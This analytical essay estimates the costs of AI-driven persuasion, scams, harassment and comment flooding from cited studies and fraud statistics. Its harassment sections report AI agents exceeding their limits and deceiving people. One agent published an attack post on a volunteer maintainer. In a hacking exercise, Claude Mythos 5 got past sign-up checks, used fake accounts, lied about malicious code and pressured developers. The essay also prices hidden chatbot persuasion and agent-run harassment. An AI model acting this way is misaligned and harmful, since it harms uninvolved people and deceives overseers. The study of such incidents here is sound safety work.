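Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the full cost of persuading people with chatbots, including the cost of getting their attention. They first tested the chatbots' persuasiveness in two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In one, a short chat about letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower "in-state" tuition fees at state colleges raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by 5 points after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case worked equally well.

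The team then ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and spent $199.74 to get 55 conversations. A second advertisement offered people $1 to chat. The team also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and compared all three with YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded |
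|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

The model cost about five cents per conversation. If it had been free, the $74 in the first row would have been $73.

The chatbot's advantage over advertising depends heavily on how much of each one's effect is assumed to survive outside a survey. People in a survey have to watch a video that they might ignore at home, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of its effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, for advertisements and assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. Using 14% for advertisements lowers their $100 to about $7, and using it for the chatbot as well raises its $74 to about $530.

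A conversation from the first Meta advertisement costs about 74 times as much as a YouTube view. If both are equally persuasive in a survey, the chatbot is cheaper per person persuaded only if more than 74 times as much of its effect carries over to real life. Someone who chooses to chat is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start, but a 74-fold difference is large. Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific, so the chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside a survey too.

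Better models narrow the gap only slightly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models had become more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments. A model twice as persuasive as an advertisement would still need its effect to survive 37 times as well. How much the effect fades matters more than how good the model is. If the 13-point effect shrank as much as the AI's did over ten months in the UK, about two points would remain, and the $74 figure would rise to about $190.

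Chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would change only about 57,000 votes, even if the chatbot worked as well as it did in the survey.

Signatures should be cheaper than changed opinions. At $3.68 per conversation and 19.7 extra signatures per 100 conversations, each extra signature costs about $19. This estimate assumes that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to mobilise as people in a paid survey.

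### Audiences that are already there

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy its users' attention, and it could add a hidden instruction to every conversation at almost no cost. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball, which was easy to notice.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot they had built. First, 3,160 registered voters spent a month getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some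 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller, three-question scale, hidden persuasion had a small effect, about a tenth that of the open conversation.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and later added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw the chatbot mention basic income. Even those who saw the arguments moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation, the researchers estimate. A typical hidden argument was 54 words, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation.

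The group also thought the chatbot was slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. A chatbot has a better chance to persuade users who bring up politics themselves, but few do. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections.

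Shoppers, by contrast, come to a shopping chatbot to make a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked a book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Only 22% of people picked a sponsored book when a search engine put these books near the top of its results, hardly more than chance, but 61% did when a chatbot was told to promote them.

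When people were warned and the sponsored books were labelled, 56% still picked a sponsored book, and the decrease could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing, 41% still picked one, and only 15% of people noticed any bias.

The seller in this case pays only for the conversation. At the 22 cents calculated earlier for ten turns with a leading model, each additional sponsored choice would cost about 57 cents. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it would cost about two cents, if that model were equally persuasive. (The study used an older DeepSeek model, which did about as well as the others.)

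But the choice didn't matter much to most participants. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, about two thirds took the money, whether or not a chatbot had steered them. The chatbot changed which book people chose, but didn't clearly make them more likely to keep it. Talking someone into an expensive purchase, or one they had not planned to make, may be much harder.

### Making propaganda and getting people to see it

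Governments and political groups also run influence operations, which spread propaganda through fake accounts. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) calculated how much LLMs could save them. News reports about Russian operations suggested that workers earned $1.41–9.53 an hour and produced 5–25 posts an hour, for an average cost of about 44 cents per post.

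Musser expected that people would still have to check most of what a model wrote. If a worker can review drafts α times as fast as they can write posts, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the model saves money when α × *p* is greater than about 1. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, each draft costs 11 cents to review, and the operation breaks even if one draft in four is usable. Musser's average break-even share over many possible values was also about 25%. If three quarters of the drafts were usable, the cost per post would fall by about two thirds, saving roughly $3 million on ten million posts.

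Those savings now look small. At DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's peak-hour prices, generating a 40-token post from a 500-token prompt costs about a fiftieth of a cent. Ten million posts would cost about $2,000 if nobody checked them, compared with $4.4 million if people wrote them all.

Musser noted that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. In 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued more broadly that propaganda was already cheap to make, and that the hard part is getting people to see it and believe it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) cites them for the view that LLMs might not have much impact on persuasion.

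Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter supports this objection. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Cheaper posts would have made little difference if they had reached the same few people.

Schroeder and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) think AI could remove some of the limits on operations run by people. They describe a "malicious AI swarm", a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, adapt to how people respond, and need little supervision. The agents could find a community, learn its slang and concerns, and take part for months while gaining followers. They could also agree with each other to make a fringe opinion appear to have wide support from people who don't know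 each other.

In the formula, a swarm replaces paid advertising with more conversation, which is now cheap. Suppose an agent writes 50 posts a day, each after reading 5,000 tokens of other people's posts and writing 200 tokens of hidden reasoning. Running it on DeepSeek's model would cost about $33 a year, while paying a person to write as many posts would cost about $8,000 at Musser's 44 cents per post.

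There is much less evidence that this works than that attention is expensive. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks to African countries, concludes that the components of swarms are emerging, but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. It distinguishes such swarms from groups of fake personas that human operators still largely direct. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, but this doesn't show that the conversations changed many minds.

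The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues believe the sites are aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training LLMs. If the propaganda ends up in a chatbot's training data, the chatbot could repeat it to its users. The results of Velez and colleagues suggest this would have a limited effect on people who never ask about the subject.

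So far, the evidence favours Kapoor and Narayanan. But it comes from studies of accounts run by people, paid advertisements and a chatbot that mentioned a policy in passing. None of them measured how many followers an AI persona could gain by spending a year in a local Facebook group, or how much those followers would trust it.

AI personas that pose as people would also have to write at a human pace, because a reply of 300 words in a second would give them away. They would then lose the speed that helped AI beat the debaters, and each might be about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater. An operator could run thousands of them at once, but would need to get and keep thousands of accounts.

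## Harassment and flooding, where the attacker seeks no profit

The condition *p* × *G* > *c* doesn't describe someone who wants to frighten an ex-partner, silence a critic or defeat a regulation. This attacker has no payment to collect or launder, and a message can do its work even if the target believes none of it. The limit is how much the attacker is willing to spend. If that budget is *B* and each hostile act costs *C*, then

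number of acts = *B* / *C*

When *C* falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, an attacker who makes no money from these acts can carry out a hundred times as many on the same budget.

An agent makes harassment cheaper for the attacker without reducing the time each act takes from the target. Suppose a stalker has an agent write 1,000 different messages at half a cent each, for $5 in total. If each takes two minutes to read, the target needs 33 hours to read them all. Some models charge even less. At its peak-hour rates, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could read 5,000 tokens about the target and write nearly 500 words for about a quarter of a cent.

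Sending the same email 1,000 times was already almost free, but a filter can block copies and the target can delete them at a glance. If every message is different, and some mention the target's children or employer, the target may feel they have to read them all in case one contains a threat they should report to the police.

People who harass others by hand mostly spend time, not money. If a 500-word message takes 15 minutes to write and two minutes to read, 1,000 of them take the harasser 250 hours and the target about 33. If the harasser instead uses an agent that takes an hour to set up, the harasser spends only that hour, while the target still loses 33.

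*B* / *C* is an upper limit on the number of messages. Someone who wants to scare one person might stop after 20, however many more they could send, and an agent would save that attacker effort without adding to the harm. But it could also make harassment tempting to people who would never have stayed angry through 250 hours of writing.

Harassers can also spend more on accounts than on messages. If a WhatsApp account that costs $1.02 to verify lasts for 20 messages, $5 pays for about 90 messages, which take three hours to read. Flooding a public email address or an online comment form avoids most of the account cost.

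### A stalker who built chatbots of his victim

In early 2025 James Florence, a Massachusetts man, agreed to plead guilty to federal cyberstalking charges. He had harassed a university professor and other women over about seven years. He created chatbots that posed as the professor on CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, two websites where users design their own chatbots. Prosecutors said that he gave the chatbots her personal details and home address, and that they invited users to her home for sex.

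The chatbots talked to strangers rather than to the professor, and any of those strangers might have gone to her door. Once Florence had set the chatbots up, the conversations took none of his time, and the websites supplied both the computing and the audience.

Florence intended all of this, and he was stalking her before such chatbots were widely available. US stalking law requires a "course of conduct", meaning repeated acts, and he had done many of these by hand. AI made one part of his campaign easier, but there is no reason to think he would have left her alone without it.

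### An agent that attacked a volunteer

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change meant to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026).

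Shambaugh had turned the code down because matplotlib requires a human to take responsibility for each contribution, and because he had set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says that describing the task took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth having.

At first nobody knew whether a person had ordered the attack. The agent's owner later came forward in an anonymous message, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work, as a kind of "social experiment". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the post or reading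 it in advance, but left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

The anonymous owner has a reason to deny giving the order, so this account may be false. If it is true, nobody wanted to hurt Shambaugh, but the owner had decided not to supervise an agent that could publish whatever it wrote. Checking each reply would have taken up the time the agent was supposed to save.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to the agent's post instead of his own account or the full discussion. This is an informal estimate, but it shows that an unsupervised agent can turn some strangers against a person. He attributes this partly to claims taking far more effort to check than to make. The news site Ars Technica then made things worse by publishing an article with AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. It later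 withdrew the article.

Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people this way. If an agent read 20,000 tokens about each target and used 2,000 to write a post, attacking 1,000 people would cost about $240 with GPT-6.2 Astra and about $8 with DeepSeek's model. Getting anyone to read the posts would be harder than producing them. The attack on Shambaugh probably spread because an AI doing such a thing was news, and the thousandth such post would not be news. But an employer who searched for the target's name might still find it.

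### An agent that invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered a more persistent agent during a hacking exercise in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model failed by the permitted methods, then detected that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It planned to put malicious code into a project that it inferred the machine used. The project's developers had no connection to the test (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

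Mythos 5 used an anonymity network and a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks. It then submitted malicious code and emailed a developer to urge approval. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model posted reassuring comments from a fake account, called the problem an "honest mistake", and tried to add the code again while appearing to remove it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

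The maintainer never accepted the change. The run ended because the agent used up its token budget "while continuing to pressure the maintainers to approve the change", according to Anthropic (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*). In terms of the model above, the agent stopped when it had used up *B*. With a larger budget it would presumably have continued.

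Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it did so to complete its task, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

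The conditions were unusually permissive, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also ruled out the intended solution. But Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions too, so the faulty instructions can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

One possible excuse is that the model mistook the developers for characters in the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that GitHub was "genuinely real", but the model apparently still treated the developers as part of the test.

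Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined this by replaying the run in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when there were enough of these edits and they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Telling an agent that it is dealing with a human being evidently doesn't reliably protect that person.

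The team then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, two other models in 7–8%, and the remaining four in 1% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of samples it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still found more of this conduct in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier OpenAI models, so the problem isn't limited to one company.

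When Mythos 5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than harm. In one simulated exercise, it couldn't get an email account or pass the CAPTCHA for a GitHub account. Difficulty getting accounts can therefore restrain an agent that isn't seeking profit, just as it restrains a scammer.

Anthropic's newer models rarely or never delivered the code. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious, because the newer models much more often identified the situation as a possible test of their behaviour, which may have improved how they acted.

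### When no one intends the harassment

Florence chose his victim and wanted her to suffer. Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer maintainer who was blocking its access to a piece of data. The agent MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, another volunteer, and if its owner is telling the truth, no person wished him harm. Harsher penalties for stalkers would not have protected either volunteer.

The budget model needs a different *B* for such cases. Nobody sets money aside for hostility, so the relevant budget is whatever the owner provides for the agent's task, and some of it ends up being spent on whoever is in the way:

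number of hostile acts = agents at work × share that turn on someone × acts by each of those agents

The number of people with a grudge limits how much harassment people order, but it doesn't limit harassment that nobody ordered. As agents get cheaper, people will run more of them and let each one try for longer, which raises the first and last terms. Better training could lower the middle term.

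Nobody has a good estimate of that share. In AISI's test, which set a difficult task with few restrictions, it was nine in 43 (21%) for Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others of similar severity. That is about one in 120 million transcripts, or about one in 2.3 million among the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.

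Neither figure applies to the agents that ordinary people run. Anthropic mainly searched its own testing and training, and all four incidents happened in hacking exercises. It was also looking for break-ins, so it might not have counted an agent that only insulted a volunteer.

### Floods of comments and bug reports

*Flooding* means sending more messages, reports or complaints than the receiver can read or check. It works on institutions the way harassment works on a person, because sending becomes cheaper but reading takes as much work as before.

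Floods of public comments are older than LLMs. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The Commission went ahead with the repeal, and in 2021 the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by the broadband industry, had spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million of them, or about 49 cents each, and its contractors filed them in the names of people who hadn't agreed. A single college student who opposed repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

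At DeepSeek's peak-hour prices, an LLM could write 8.5 million different comments of nearly 500 words each for about $10,000. The contractors' fee also covered names and addresses, which a model can't legitimately supply, so the whole campaign wouldn't become 400 times cheaper. The comments would also be harder to recognise, which is the larger change. The data scientist Jeff Kao spotted more than a million of the 2017 comments because a program had built them from the same sentences, swapping in synonyms.

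Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model much weaker than today's. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, he submitted 1,001 generated comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme to a US government website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. People who tried to tell generated comments from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done, and it removed the generated comments.

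US agencies have some protection because they must respond to the significant points in comments, not count votes. An official can answer 10,000 people who make the same point with one paragraph. This helps less if an LLM writes 1,000 different objections, each with its own invented evidence. The agency could use an LLM to sort the comments, and DeepSeek's model could read one of that length for about a fiftieth of a cent, but finding out which claims are true is much harder.

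Checking is the greatest burden when it takes an expert. Volunteers maintain curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, and until January 2026 the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour each and sometimes for much longer.

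A false report that occupies three people for half an hour takes 1.5 person-hours. When 15% of reports are real, the team spends about eight person-hours on false reports for every real flaw, and at 5% it spends about 28. Most of the false reports weren't obvious AI junk, so filtering out that junk would save only part of this time.

Most of the people sending these reports wanted the reward rather than to hurt curl, so the ordinary profit condition applied to them. The project had paid over $100,000 for 87 flaws, an average of a little more than $1,000 each. At a cent per report, sending one would be worthwhile even with a one in 100,000 chance of success. Stenberg first threatened to ban people who sent junk, and then ended the rewards. That reduced *G* to whatever a reporter gains in reputation.

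By spring 2026, Stenberg was saying that much of the junk had gone, but that curl was getting more reports than ever. Many were good and had been produced with the help of AI, and they took up hours of his day. Accurate reports can overload volunteers too, though they make the software safer.

Matplotlib's maintainers have faced a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, which gives no counts. Some of it came from people pasting in a model's output and some from agents working alone. Rejecting the agents' code without a detailed review is a sensible way to save time, but a rejection of this kind led MJ Rathbun to attack Shambaugh.

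### Whether harassment has increased

These cases show that AI can make harassment and flooding cheaper, but not that people now suffer more harassment overall. They became known for reasons that have little to do with how common such conduct is. Shambaugh has a blog with readers, and his attacker identified itself as an AI. The professor's case reached a federal court. AISI records everything its test agents do, yet it discovered the incident only because its security staff noticed traffic to an anonymity network.

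Someone who gets 50 abusive emails usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them, and police have little reason to find out if the threats are the same either way. Cases involving AI are therefore easy to miss when its use isn't obvious. When someone does notice, these cases attract more press coverage than other harassment, so the number of news stories could rise much faster than the number of victims.

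AI-written harassment could increase without increasing the total amount of harassment. A stalker who once wrote 20 messages by hand might now have a model write the same 20. If most harassers did the same, the share of abuse written by AI could approach 100% while the total hardly changed.

Surveys that ask the same questions every year could show whether more people are being harassed, particularly if they also asked how many messages each person received and how much the messages differed. The number of different messages per victim should rise sharply if harassers used to stop because they ran out of time, and stay about the same if they stopped because they had made their point. These surveys would miss an agent that bullies a stranger to finish its work, unless the stranger realised it was an agent or its owner read its records.

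## Whether cheaper attacks add up to more harm

Making a scam cheaper to run doesn't necessarily increase the public's total losses, because new scammers who go after the same people may mostly take victims from each other. Herley and Florêncio made this argument about phishing in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), long before anyone could automate the conversation as well as the email.

### Scammers competing for the same victims

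Herley and Florêncio borrowed their model from H. Scott Gordon, an economist who studied fishing in the 1950s. Anyone with a boat can fish in the open sea. Every boat leaves fewer fish for the others, and boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing, including what the crew could have earned in another job. Phishing is also open to anyone, and when one phisher steals a dollar, the others can no longer steal it.

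Let R(N) be the total takings from N attempts, and let C be the cost of one attempt, including the attacker's time. New attackers arrive, and existing ones do more, as long as the average attempt brings in more than it costs. They stop when

R(N) / N = C

At that point, total takings equal total costs, and the average attacker earns no more than they would elsewhere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scammers could take at most $10 million a year from some population, however many attempts they made, and that a million attempts would bring in half of that. A simple curve that fits is R(N) = $10 million × N / (N + 1 million), where R is the amount taken in a year and N is the number of attempts. The first attempts bring in about $10 each, and later ones bring in less. The last column of the table assumes that each attempt wastes one minute of somebody's time, worth $25 an hour.

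| Cost of one attempt | Attempts | Total takings | Value of time wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 million | $5 million | $0.4 million |
| $1 | 9 million | $9 million | $3.8 million |
| 10 cents | 99 million | $9.9 million | $41 million |
| 1 cent | 999 million | $9.99 million | $416 million |

When the cost falls from $1 to one cent, the number of attempts rises 111-fold and takings rise by 11%. The wasted time grows with the number of attempts, so the externality ratio gets much worse. A scammer who pays ten cents per attempt while everyone else still pays $1 makes a profit of 90 cents each time, but only until others copy the method.

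Takings rise much more, by 80%, when the cost falls from $5 to $1, so the effect of cheap agents on theft depends on how expensive the scam was before. It also depends on the costs that agents don't reduce. If accounts cost five cents per attempt, scammers can make at most 199 million attempts, even if conversation is free.

### Whether takings level off or fall

In Herley and Florêncio's own version, takings eventually fall, just as a catch shrinks when overfishing leaves too few fish to breed. They also expected victims to become more careful with their remaining money, so that each stolen dollar would put more than one dollar out of phishers' reach. They concluded that easier phishing would lower total losses, and that the growing volume of phishing emails was a sign that phishing was failing.

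That conclusion holds only once there are so many attempts that more would reduce total takings. Suppose the average return per attempt falls in a straight line, from $10 for the first attempts to nothing at four million. If an attempt costs $8, scammers make 800,000 attempts and take $6.4 million. At $5, they make two million and take $10 million, the maximum. At $1, they make 3.6 million and take only $3.6 million.

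Herley and Florêncio assumed that phishing was past its peak, which was reasonable for a crime that cost so little per email. Scams that need hours of human conversation cost far more per attempt, and some may not have reached their peak. If so, cheaper agents would increase takings before competition reduced them.

The comparison with fish is also weak because overfishing leaves fewer fish to breed, while a scam victim still receives their next salary after losing the last one. So I think takings are more likely to level off than to collapse, unless people become much harder to fool.

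Reaching this balance takes time. Herley and Florêncio cite the English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships from 1625 to 1630, whose unusually high profits disappeared within four years. Scammers who adopt agents early could also make unusually high profits for a few years. The number of attempts can also rise past the balance, because stories about easy money attract beginners who don't know how little the average phisher makes. Experienced phishers may then earn more by selling tools to the beginners than by phishing. Exaggerated stories about AI scams could attract people in the same way, and an agent lets them try for a few dollars.

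Florêncio and Herley later extended the argument to cybercrime in general. "Cybercrime billionaires are hard to locate because there aren't any," they wrote in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2012). The $14 billion bitcoin seizure in the Prince Holding Group case counts against that claim. But their model describes a crime that anyone can take up, whereas running a scam compound requires land, guards and protection from officials. Those barriers may be why the owners can keep large profits. If AI agents let small gangs run the same scams from a flat, the owners could lose some of their profits to competitors, though victims wouldn't necessarily lose any less.

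### What could raise the ceiling

The $10 million ceiling in the example assumes a fixed set of scams and victims. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, many attacks can't make money even though many profitable targets exist. Cheaper attempts would make some of these attacks profitable, and those attacks would reach victims no earlier scam would have reached. Cheaper attempts also bring in the people whom human scammers screened out. In the earlier example based on Herley's figures, including these people roughly tripled the number of victims.

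Better persuasion also raises the ceiling on takings, and once attempts are cheap, this matters more than cutting their cost further. In the table, cutting the cost per attempt from $1 to ten cents raises takings from $9 million to $9.9 million. If agents could also persuade 50% more people, the ceiling would be $15 million and takings would reach $14.9 million.

New ways of reaching people can also increase total harm without any AI. Reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. Some of this growth probably came from scams that would otherwise have started with a phone call or an email, but total reported losses also rose steeply over the same years.

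Extra defences can offset a growing number of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) calculates how many are needed for AI-run attacks on computer systems. If an attack has to get past *n* independent defences, each of which fails with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With three defences that each fail one time in ten, one attack in 1,000 gets through. A fourth such defence cuts that to one in 10,000, which offsets a tenfold increase in attacks.

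This is less reassuring for scams than for break-ins, because the failure of one defence against a scam can disable the others. Someone who believes the scammer may lie to the bank's fraud team and hide the payment from their family.

### People who stop answering

People who get scam calls every day may stop answering calls from strangers. In the model, this reduces victim density, which lowers the ceiling. If half of all potential victims stopped answering, the $10 million ceiling would fall to $5 million, and at ten cents per attempt scammers would take $4.9 million instead of $9.9 million.

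If people stop answering messages, harm may fall by less than the number of replies, because the most suspicious people will probably stop first. Those who still answer would then be easier to fool on average. Scammers would also waste less on those who stopped, since an unanswered message costs very little.

People who stop answering calls will miss some they need, such as one from a hospital or from a bank that has noticed a fraud. Fraud statistics don't include this loss. Herley and Florêncio thought the damage to trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the stolen money, and that phishing would be a major problem even if it stole nothing. If reported losses fall because people have stopped talking to strangers, the total harm may not have fallen.

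There is little evidence on how far this has gone. According to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), Americans made about 48% fewer reports of unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2021, when they made about five million. There may have been fewer unwanted calls, but scammers may also have moved to text messages and social media, or people may have stopped picking up or reporting the calls. The number of reports alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

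### What the fraud statistics show

US losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center have grown. Online fraud accounted for about 85% of the 2025 total (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026).

| Year | Reported losses | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
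| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI agents didn't cause that growth, and whatever did may still be increasing losses.

The FTC's figures show a similar trend, though they overlap with the FBI's because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, put reported fraud losses at $15.9 billion in 2025, up from just over $12 billion the year before. The FTC attributes most of the growth since 2020 to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. In the FBI's data, complaints rose by only 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700.

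I would expect a different pattern if cheap conversation were the main cause, because a theft of $100,000 could always pay for human labour. However, people may be less likely to report small losses, which could partly hide a wave of small thefts.

One figure that does fit the idea of more scammers sharing a limited supply of victims is the average loss per complaint of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which fell by about 16% in 2025, to roughly $117,000. Complaints rose by 48%, but total losses rose by only 25%, to $7.2 billion. Scammers may have started reaching less wealthy people, or victims with smaller losses may have become more willing to report them. Among people aged 60 and over, though, the average loss in investment complaints of all kinds rose by about 7%.

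The figures for phishing are mixed too. In 2008, Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year, but warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. In 2025, the FBI recorded $216 million in losses from phishing and spoofing, 1% of all the losses it recorded. That figure understates the role of phishing because the FBI puts each complaint in only one category, so it may count a phishing email that leads to a fake invoice as a different crime. But among people aged 60 and over, phishing complaints rose about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025 and losses about 23-fold, with no sign of levelling off.

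The FTC received roughly one million reports of imposter scams in 2025. About four in five involved no loss, and the median loss among the others was $700, according to Quartz (2026). Total losses were over $3.5 billion, so the average loss when money was lost must have been around $17,500, or 25 times the median. A small number of very large thefts accounts for most of the money, so a change in those thefts can hide changes in what everyone else loses.

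Most victims don't report fraud. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 6%, reported losses would rise by a quarter without any additional fraud. The FBI's total rose by about as much in 2025.

Estimates that correct for under-reporting are much higher and much less certain. The FTC said the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as much as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported figure. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put online losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

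Scaling up a few reports also magnifies mistakes. Herley and Florêncio describe an FTC survey of 4,917 adults in which one person claimed to have lost $485,000 to identity theft. The survey's researchers doubted the claim and left it out. Including it would have raised the estimate of national losses from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's latest report separately lists 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million.

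A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI. That would include a fake investment in an AI company, even if a person wrote every message. The count leaves out victims who never realised they were talking to a model, and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Only 2.7% of complaints about romance and other confidence scams mentioned AI, although ChatGPT was by then an everyday tool in scam compounds.

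The Consumer Federation of America estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is almost exactly the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor of about seven, so the estimate probably has the same flaws and isn't separate evidence.

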